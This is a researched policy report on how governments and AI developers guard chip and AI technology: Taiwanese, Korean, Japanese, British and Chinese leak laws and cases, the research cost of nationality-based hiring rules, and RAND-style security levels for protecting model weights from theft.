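In May 2022 Taiwan's legislature made it a national security crime to take, copy, use or disclose trade secrets in a "national core key technology" for a foreign country or an organisation it controls, or intending to use them abroad. The offence carries five to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million), according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Courts can raise the fine to as much as ten times the offender's profit. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations* explains that a company can also be liable if an employee commits the crime at work. The law applies equally to Taiwanese engineers and to any foreign recipient, unlike American deemed export rules, which depend on an employee's citizenship.

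Prosecutors could not use the new offence until the government decided which technologies it covered. The first list came out in December 2023, about a year and a half after the law passed. It had 22 entries, including 14-nanometre chipmaking, according to Wang's *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security*. Nanometre figures are names for generations of chip, and smaller ones are newer. By November 2025 the list had 42 entries, about a quarter of them in semiconductors, according to the lawyer Chang's *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*.

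Prosecutor Liu Yi-chun told the Taipei Times (2023) that the law makes convictions harder to win, because the state has to prove both that the information was a trade secret and that it belonged to a core technology. Liu preferred South Korea's law, which makes unauthorised access to a core technology a crime in itself.

Since April 2023, people who work on core technologies with more than a set amount of state funding have also needed permission to travel to China. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the job, and violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (Chung and Chin, 2023, *Rules for travel to China updated*). When the government proposed the rule, the Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, told the Taipei Times (2021) that it covered too few people to stop theft. The rule does not cover engineers whose work is funded entirely by private chipmakers,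 or meetings held in Taiwan, where the best-documented leak took place.

### The 2-nanometre case

Chen Li-ming left TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells machines to TSMC. In August 2023, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, his former colleague Wu Ping-chun opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on a work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen, according to Domino Theory. Another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, did the same at home in May 2025. A third, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent pictures of files on the generation of chips after that.

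Chen Li-ming wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy more of them. TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on July 8, 2025, almost two years after the first photographs. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports. The court gave Ko credit for helping to establish the facts. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million, but the subsidiary could avoid the fine by paying NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury.

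The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' last appeals on July 30, 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. A Tokyo Electron employee convicted of destroying evidence was still appealing.

Taiwan therefore went from a company's report to final sentences in just over a year, which is fast for a trade-secret case. But the law did not deter these engineers. Chen Wei-chieh began copying files in May 2024, and Ko showed his laptop screen a year later, when the technology was already on the protected list. Tokyo Electron said it found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached anyone else, although investigators found TSMC secrets still in its subsidiary's cloud storage. If the leak went no further, that was mostly because of TSMC's own checks. Nationality rules would not have helped either, since the recipient was a supplier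 from a friendly country.

Prosecutors have since brought a case with an alleged Chinese buyer. In July 2026 they charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 documents while setting up a chip-materials company in China with a partner from Hong Kong. They are seeking a seven-year sentence. TSMC itself discovered the copying and recovered all the documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military.

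The authorities also invoked the 2022 law over Lo Wei-jen, an executive who went from TSMC to the American chipmaker Intel, according to The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets*. TSMC accuses Lo of leaking secrets. An American AI company that hires from abroad could face action under a similar law.

### Chinese companies under other names

Chinese companies need approval to operate in Taiwan, and some hide who owns them to avoid applying for it. In 2020 a chip designer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, took a job at roughly double the usual pay with what he believed was an American firm, Blue Ocean Smart System. The colleagues who received his designs were all in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and it closed, but the designs had already reached China.

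Over six years, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau completed 166 investigations of technology companies suspected of hiding Chinese ties, according to figures it gave Rest of World for *Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs* (2026). The magazine found court records for 36 of the investigations, all of which ended in convictions. The convictions were for doing business without approval, according to *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026). Prosecutors in Hsinchu charge about 70 percent of their illegal-operation cases but only about 20 percent of their trade-secret cases. Proving that a company lacks a permit takes much less evidence than proving that a particular secret went to a rival.

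Ownership rules are useful because they let the state close a front company without showing what its engineers gave away. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, allegedly used a company posing as Samoan, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. But the closures can come late. One unapproved research office, which prosecutors say had recruited more than 70 engineers for the phone maker OnePlus, had been running since 2014.

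Hui He, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks poaching has slowed in the last three to five years, partly because of stricter American and Taiwanese rules and partly because of China's larger supply of home-grown chip engineers. But it hasn't stopped. In the summer of 2026, investigators searched 64 sites in a case against 17 Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*. The former Blue Ocean engineer did turn down another offer from a company he couldn't identify, which suggests the raids have made at least some engineers warier.

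### South Korea and Samsung's memory chips

South Korea's 2006 Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the government designate national core technologies, now more than 70, in fields such as memory chips, displays and batteries. A company that developed one with state research money needs approval to export it or to sell itself to a foreign buyer. Companies with other core technologies must notify the government, which can intervene. Leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. In July 2025 the maximum fine rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (over $4 million), and prosecutors now have to prove only that the person knew the technology would be used abroad, not that they intended it to be.

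South Korea's National Police Agency reported solving nine cases of technology leaking abroad in 2021, 27 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. China was the destination in 20 of the 2024 cases and 18 of the 2025 cases. Better policing may explain part of the rise, but the cases show that a law with heavy penalties, in force since 2007, has not made leaks rare.

The most damaging known case involved DRAM, the main working memory in computers. A former Samsung department head surnamed Kim joined the new Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2016 and, according to prosecutors, helped it obtain Samsung's 18-nanometre process. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won developing the technology. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison at his first trial.

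In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people. They said that before leaving Samsung, one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which left no electronic trace. CXMT had been mass-producing DRAM of that class since 2023, when it became the first Chinese company to do so. Its engineers might eventually have managed this without Samsung's process, since the company had also legally acquired technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. But a prison sentence nine years after Kim changed jobs could not undo the transfer of Samsung's process.

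### How much time the rules bought

Taiwan's makers of DRAM and flat panels, two older parts of the industry, now play a marginal role in the world market. The Taipei Times (2025) blames Chinese rivals that combined state money with Taiwanese talent. Most of the decline came before the 2022 law, so it is weak evidence of whether the law works. It does suggest that hiring engineers helps a rival catch up when the rival can also buy the machines.

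Rules on individual engineers have mostly caused short delays. Liang Mong-song, a senior research executive, left TSMC in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but the final ruling came only about four months before the ban expired. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. Taiwan's 2022 law might not have stopped him, because it punishes misuse of trade secrets, and an experienced engineer can be valuable to a new employer without taking any.

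Experts estimate that China is three to ten years behind TSMC in leading-edge chipmaking. Personnel rules may explain part of that gap, but Western controls on chipmaking machines probably explain more. A chipmaking process has hundreds of steps tuned to particular equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that stealing a process without also stealing the factory is now close to impossible, which is why Chinese companies concentrate on hiring engineers.

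A rival that learns a new AI training method can try it on any large cluster of suitable processors, without rebuilding a factory. So if Taiwan's and South Korea's chip rules have mainly delayed rivals and punished offenders, similar rules for AI methods would probably delay rivals for less time. Even a quick conviction for stealing model weights would not disable the copied file.

### Japan's test of foreign influence

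Japan used to treat a foreign national as a resident after six months in the country, or as soon as they took a job there, and from then on employers could share controlled technology with them without a licence. Since May 2022 the economy ministry has also required a licence for residents under strong foreign influence. It defines three categories:

- people whose contract with a foreign government or company obliges them to follow its instructions
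- people who receive large financial benefits from a foreign government, which the ministry sets at a quarter or more of their annual income
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

Japanese citizens can fall into any of the three categories. A Chinese engineer with no such ties needs no licence, while a Japanese professor on a Chinese government stipend might need one. This is a better test of risk than nationality, and it spares most foreign staff, but employers largely depend on a signed declaration, which a recruited agent can falsify.

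Requiring a licence to show someone technology also does little to control technology that the person creates. In February 2025, a Tokyo court gave a Chinese researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state laboratory, a suspended prison sentence for emailing his own research on fluorine compounds to a Chinese company in 2018. He had worked at the laboratory since 2002.

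Japan had no general clearance system for economic secrets until May 2025, when a 2024 law took effect. The law covers information that the government holds and designates as important, such as weaknesses in critical infrastructure and supply chains. Officials check a person's criminal record, finances, drug and alcohol use, mental health and foreign ties, including the nationality of close relatives. The person must consent to the check, and a clearance lasts up to ten years. Anyone who leaks the information faces up to five years in prison. The law does not cover a company's own secrets, so it would not cover a Japanese AI developer's weights unless the government held related information and designated it. The law is too new for there to be a record of how many leaks it has prevented or missed.

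### Britain's vetting of researchers

Foreign postgraduates need a certificate from Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), run by the Foreign Office, before they can get a visa to study sensitive subjects, including many in engineering, physics and computing. Officials check each applicant's background and research topic for links to weapons programmes. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other partners are exempt.

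The Foreign Office refused ATAS certificates to 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures *The Guardian* published in 2023. Refusals rose partly because the government extended the scheme to advanced conventional weapons technology in 2020 and to visiting researchers as well as students in 2021. Even so, the 2022 figure is far higher than the three deemed export refusals in the United States in 2001. ATAS can stop a transfer before it starts, because a person who is refused never enters the laboratory. The government does not say how many of those refused posed a real risk, or how many went on to study the same subject in another country. The scheme also gives officials no information about what researchers with certificates do after graduating.

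Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets the government block sales of knowledge as well as purchases of shares. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, before the technology changed hands. Later that year it ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory, which Nexperia had fully taken over in 2021. Like the late American orders, this one came after the buyer had owned the business for more than a year.

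### China's controls on its own talent

China uses the same kinds of rule to keep AI know-how at home. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal information. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Of the measures compared here, only keeping researchers in the country directly stops them from taking what they remember to a job at a foreign laboratory. It also limits their freedom far more than Taiwan's travel permits do, and researchers could still share what they know over an encrypted call.

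Meta's purchase of Manus, which had moved its headquarters to Singapore, tested China's ownership rules. Meta announced the deal in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January, and the *Financial Times* reported in March that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. China could still act against the company after its move to Singapore, mainly because the founders were still within Beijing's reach. But the order came four months after the announcement, and Meta would keep any knowledge that Manus staff had already shared.

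On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad but would not cover foreign customers' use of it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The June order against Anthropic did not make that distinction. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, including much of what Chinese developers have shared so far, so the controls would matter most if those developers stopped publishing their best models. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

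## What do rules based on nationality cost AI research?

Among AI researchers at American institutions, about as many took their first degree in China as in the United States. A rule that sorts staff by nationality would therefore affect a large share of these researchers. The harm to research depends on how many researchers would leave or stop coming, and where they would work instead.

### How many researchers come from abroad

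Frontier developers do not publish the nationality or visa status of their staff, so the available counts rely on substitutes such as conference papers and degrees. Just Security cites an estimate by CSET for leading researchers in the United States. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and traced the education of almost 4,000 authors. It also looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) covers graduates, and IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) covers start-ups on a *Forbes* list.

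| Group | Date | Measure of origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers in the US | July 2023 | Birth or education abroad | About 70% |
| NeurIPS authors at US institutions | December 2025 | First degree | About 35% from China, about 35% from the US |
| GPT-5 contributors | 2025 | Any degree from a Chinese institution | 15% |
| AI-related doctorates from US universities | January 2025 report | Citizenship | Nearly half non-citizens |
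| Top US AI start-ups | April 2025 | Founders' birthplace | 25 of 42 had an immigrant founder |

The GPT-5 figure probably understates the share among researchers, because the 483 contributors include marketing, design and leadership staff. Conference papers probably overstate the share at frontier developers, because those developers publish less and many of the American authors work at universities, which have a lot of foreign students. A leaked staff list for Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory described half of the members as coming from China, which suggests that some teams depend on Chinese researchers even more than universities do.

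A nationality rule would cover fewer people than these figures suggest. Someone who earned a first degree in China may since have become an American citizen or permanent resident, and the export rules don't treat either as a foreign person. Visa figures exist mainly for whole companies. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025) reports that Meta received about 6,300 approvals for H-1B skilled-worker visas in 2025, but the total includes renewals and engineers who do no AI work.

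Better figures exist for people at the start of their careers. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2020, 46 percent of new science and engineering doctorates from American universities went to people on temporary visas, and 17 percent went to Chinese students on those visas. These graduates can remain foreign persons for a long time because American law limits each country to about 7 percent of employment-based green cards a year. Chinese and Indian engineers often wait years longer than French engineers with the same job.

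### Where they work and where they go

The largest count of AI researchers by where they work is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and compared them with a sample from 2022.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
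| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 and 2025 counts are not perfectly comparable. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the 2022 count used a small random sample, while the 2025 count used the career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission site. Researchers with complete profiles may differ from the rest. But *The Economist* put 37 percent of authors in China and 32 percent in the United States, so the shift is probably real.

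The American share fell while NeurIPS was growing fast. The conference accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, about 60 percent more authors were working in the United States in 2025 than in 2022. The country still gains far more researchers than it loses. Ma and Yang found a net inflow of 2,145 people in their 2025 sample, and 30 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States for every American researcher working in China.

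Chinese AI researchers who were already established in the United States have mostly stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie study, tracked 100 people with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share of stayers could plausibly be from 79 to 92 percent. That range includes the historical rate of about 90 percent for Chinese students who come for a doctorate.

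The ten who went to China were influential for such a small group. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior roles at technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 set up Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

Younger researchers return to China more often. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, *The Economist* found that 12 percent had returned in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. The later figure includes people who graduated after 2019, so it is consistent with the follow-up of the 100. A larger group never went abroad, which is the main reason the share of Chinese graduates working in China has risen.

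### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. Xie and colleagues count about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and about two dozen facing criminal charges. Many cases concerned undisclosed Chinese ties on grant applications and involved no allegation of spying. Prosecutors dropped all charges against the MIT engineer Gang Chen a year after his arrest, but his laboratory had already closed. When the department ended the programme in early 2022, it cited "perceptions that it unfairly painted" Chinese Americans as disloyal, according to Physics World.

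Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again. The researchers warn that these figures probably exaggerate the effect. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group formed in response to Chen's arrest, and people who felt strongly were more likely to answer. Many more people also think about leaving than leave.

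Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved from the United States to China. The number moving each year had been climbing since before 2010, and among engineers and computer scientists it climbed faster after 2018. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports that departures of China-born scientists to all countries rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, with two-thirds going to China. These are correlations, and scientists had other reasons to leave in the same years, including better pay and equipment at Chinese universities, the pandemic, and a rise in anti-Asian abuse. The number who returned was very small compared with the number who stayed.

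Some evidence that researchers cite for damage to computer science is weaker than it looks. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) reports that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had joined after 2018, and treats this as a sign that older colleagues had left. But the group had been growing by around 10 percent a year since 2000, a rate that doubles it in about seven years. About half the professors would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

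### A causal estimate from medical research

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from another crackdown that began in 2018. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and 90 percent concerned China.

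*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. The researchers measured how each group's output changed after 2018 and attributed the difference between the changes to the investigations. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general shortage of funding. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the investigations, and their trends did match before 2018.

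After 2018, scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer medical papers than expected from the comparison, and those papers received about 10 percent fewer citations. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was widest in fields that relied most on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. Fewer than one in 100 scientists in the group with Chinese ties were investigated, so most of the loss must have come from people nobody had accused. In interviews, scientists said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese colleagues and had lost access to students from China.

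Part of the later decline could be due to China closing its borders and laboratories for longer than most countries. Citations may also have fallen because Chinese scientists stopped citing former partners. If so, the research itself may have declined by less than 10 percent. The China Initiative was running at the same time, so the estimate reflects the whole climate of suspicion, not only the NIH letters.

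It is also uncertain how well the result applies to AI companies. Medical researchers depend on federal grants and usually want to publish, while a frontier developer pays its own researchers and keeps their methods secret. The result still suggests that a rule aimed at a few people can change the behaviour of many others. But such a rule might harm a company mostly through resignations and refused job offers, which Jia and colleagues did not design their study to measure.

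International collaboration levelled off in the same period. Among papers with NIH funding, the share with a foreign co-author rose from 30.1 percent in 2014 to 34.1 percent in 2018, then fell to 31.9 percent in 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*. These figures do not show what caused the change.

### The 2020 proclamation on graduate students

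In May 2020 President Trump signed a proclamation barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. It exempts undergraduates, and President Biden left it in place. CSET estimated in 2021 that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate degrees in science and engineering each year.

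The proclamation's effect on AI research is hard to isolate because it came into force in June 2020, when the pandemic had closed American consulates in China. Ma and Yang name tighter visa rules, including the proclamation, and China's booming AI industry as the two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates stay at home, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. A researcher could better estimate the proclamation's effect by comparing applicants from Chinese universities with known military links to similar applicants from universities without them, before and after 2020.

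Visa policy may matter less than the job market. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) found that the flow of technology workers into the United States began to fall more than two years before the 2025 policy changes, largely because American companies were hiring less.

The government has since proposed further restrictions. According to Stan, it wants to charge $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a university laboratory probably could not. In July 2026 it proposed tighter rules for foreign students, which it says will reduce visa fraud and strengthen national security (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). A month later China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) described a proposal to restrict federally funded research with China. The Chinese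 state owns the newspaper, but if the NIH result is a guide, American academics have reason to worry about such a rule.

### What employers may lawfully do

Some companies have read export rules as permission to hire only citizens, and the Justice Department has penalised several of them. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent permanent residents. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship, as a contract for classified work does.

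Deemed export rules rarely trigger that exception, because they require a licence only for foreign persons, and their definition of a foreign person excludes everyone the Act protects from citizenship discrimination. An AI company that advertised a job involving controlled chip designs as "US citizens only" would therefore turn away refugees and green card holders whom the export rules allow it to employ without a licence.

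Engineers on work visas have less protection. The Act's ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover them, so a company can usually reject a visa holder to avoid applying for a licence. But the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans companies with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin against anyone, including visa holders. A company that rejected engineers from China for work that needs no licence but hired engineers from India could face a claim. The 1964 Act has its own exception for jobs with security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a general feeling that Chinese staff are risky would not qualify.

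The settlements involve fairly small sums. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 after it limited a document-review project to US citizens because it misread the arms export rules. Honda Aircraft paid about $44,600 in 2019 over job advertisements based on the same mistake. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023, partly because its export checks required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. The department also sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging it discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying by wrongly claiming export law barred it from hiring them. The government dropped that case in 2025 without a ruling on the allegations.

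A company that breaks export rules risks far larger fines than one that wrongly excludes people, and its staff can go to prison. Cadence, for example, agreed to pay $95 million. Companies therefore have a financial reason to exclude too many people, and some of the harm nationality rules do to AI research probably comes from companies applying them to staff they do not cover.

### The case for paying the cost

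Officials who favour restrictions say the Chinese state uses ordinary researchers to gather technology. Fortune (2024) reports that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, accused Beijing in 2020 of using students to collect intellectual property. The 2020 proclamation gave the same reason. Alex Joske, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found in 2018 that China's military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, and that some had hidden where they worked. In 2020 American prosecutors charged several visiting researchers with concealing military service on their visa applications, but dropped five of the cases a year later.

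This argument could hold even if most Chinese researchers are loyal. A loyal engineer may have parents in China whom officials can threaten, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Vetting is poor at predicting who will give in to such pressure. A company that cannot tell which engineers are at risk might reasonably keep all its Chinese engineers away from its most valuable secrets, even knowing that this wrongs nearly all of them.

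Supporters can also point out that the measured losses are small. Medical output fell by 2 percent, and 87 of 100 established AI researchers stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and years of hostile rhetoric. The value of a frontier model to a rival's military might outweigh those losses. Students who never come to the United States also cannot take its companies' secrets home.

Both supporters and opponents of restrictions can cite Yang Zhilin's career. Supporters can argue that an American university trained the founder of a leading Chinese competitor, while opponents can argue that the United States failed to keep a gifted researcher.

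### The reply that restrictions send talent to rivals

The standard historical example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected he was a communist. They kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. The delay did not help much, because his ability to solve new problems mattered more than what he already knew.

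*Just Security* expects the same for AI, and argues that shutting out foreign talent would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. It names China as the main alternative, with recruitment programmes such as Qiming, which offers salaries above $100,000, research grants and help with housing. The loss of future students may be greater than the loss of current staff. A scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* argues that fewer doctoral students now will mean fewer postdoctoral researchers and professors later.

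The best causal evidence on where skilled work goes when visas are restricted comes from the H-1B programme. The economist Britta Glennon compared American multinationals that relied heavily on these visas with others after Congress let the annual cap fall sharply in 2004. The companies that relied heavily on the visas expanded their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. This supports the claim that restrictions move skilled work abroad, but much of that work stayed inside American companies. An American developer that moved foreign researchers to London would keep their skills, but under the deemed export rules it would still need licences to show them listed technology.

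China also struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers, despite a new visa for scientists and large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). If an American company turned away a French or Indian engineer, that engineer would be more likely to go to Europe, Canada or Singapore than to China. The warning about rivals therefore applies mainly to Chinese researchers, who are also the people restrictions usually target.

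Looser rules would not bring every Chinese AI researcher to the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports a study by researchers at Stanford and its Hoover Institution which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained or worked abroad, including some on the DeepSeek team. Some researchers who leave a job over American attitudes to China stay in the country. Yao Shunyu remained in the United States when he moved from Anthropic to Google. He left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly called China a security threat, according to The Lowdown Blog (2025).

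Harsh rules can also make spies harder to catch. When the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to revive the China Initiative, the Biden administration objected that it could make victims and witnesses less willing to cooperate with prosecutors, according to Asia Times. Colleagues can often notice something odd, but they are less likely to report it if they expect investigators to suspect them too.

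Whether a ban on foreign staff would be worthwhile depends mainly on how often foreign employees leak something valuable. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that one of them passes on methods that shorten an American developer's lead by four months, and that a ban would prevent half of these leaks. On average the ban would save 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 months of lead a year. If it slowed the developer's own research by more than about 3 percent (0.4 months in 12), it would do more harm than good. Losing a third of the research staff would almost certainly slow it by more than that.

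If such a leak were certain every year, the ban would save two months a year, and the developer could accept a slowdown of up to 17 percent. The ban would be harder to justify if some of the excluded researchers joined Chinese laboratories and sped them up. Graded vetting, which restricts only the few people who can reach the most sensitive material, would slow research much less and could prevent some of the same leaks.

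## How far can technical security protect weights without nationality rules?

A developer can also protect its weights by making them hard for anyone to copy. Servers that can send data out only very slowly hinder thieves whatever their nationality, and the company does not have to turn away any researchers. Such measures could replace a nationality rule only if they could stop a foreign intelligence service that has someone inside the company. They also slow research, since nearly all the people who must work under them are honest.

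### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND introduced its scale of security levels. Its researchers divided hacking operations into five groups by skill and resources, and defined each level as the security a company needs to withstand the next group up. They used expert interviews to write a benchmark for each level, a rough minimum of what the company would have to do. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

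| Level | Attackers the company can probably withstand | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers and encrypted there, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying |
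| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no phones or USB sticks near the servers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection |

RAND's security levels first include insider threats at SL3. From that level up, a company has to assume that an attacker already works there or has taken over the laptop of someone who does. Limiting what any one account can do helps in both cases, even if the company doesn't know who is using the account. The company also needs independent layers of defence, each meant to hold if all the others fail. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

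RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even if a company met the whole SL5 benchmark, some experts would still think a determined state could get in.

### The draft SL5 standard

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard, which includes the staff vetting described earlier. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only what a company must start preparing years in advance, such as buildings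 and chips.

Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only approved programs. Most researchers would work outside the enclaves and send requests to the model.

A model on such a network could not serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly considering a company that is close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that still depended on customers would have to sell a weaker model or keep some copies under looser protection. RAND's SL5 benchmark does not require complete isolation for copies that serve customers.

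### Where developers stand

RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance and did not set up a way to certify companies. Outsiders therefore have to judge a developer mostly by what it publishes about itself.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the tiers in its voluntary safety policy, and that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. The company aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders from stealing weights. That level of protection is close to RAND's SL3.

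Anthropic's security aim left out state hackers, sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* counts an insider as sophisticated if they have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore did not claim it could stop a foreign agent on the team that handles the weights, who is the person a nationality rule is supposed to keep out.

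Other developers had promised less. Nevo wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, and OpenAI had reportedly moved some of its technology to offline computers by then. But Nevo judged overall that it would be years before the United States could protect AI systems against the most capable states.

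Anthropic has since raised its target. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve weight security and alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay, but the next generation needed a higher standard than Anthropic had at the time. He might extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

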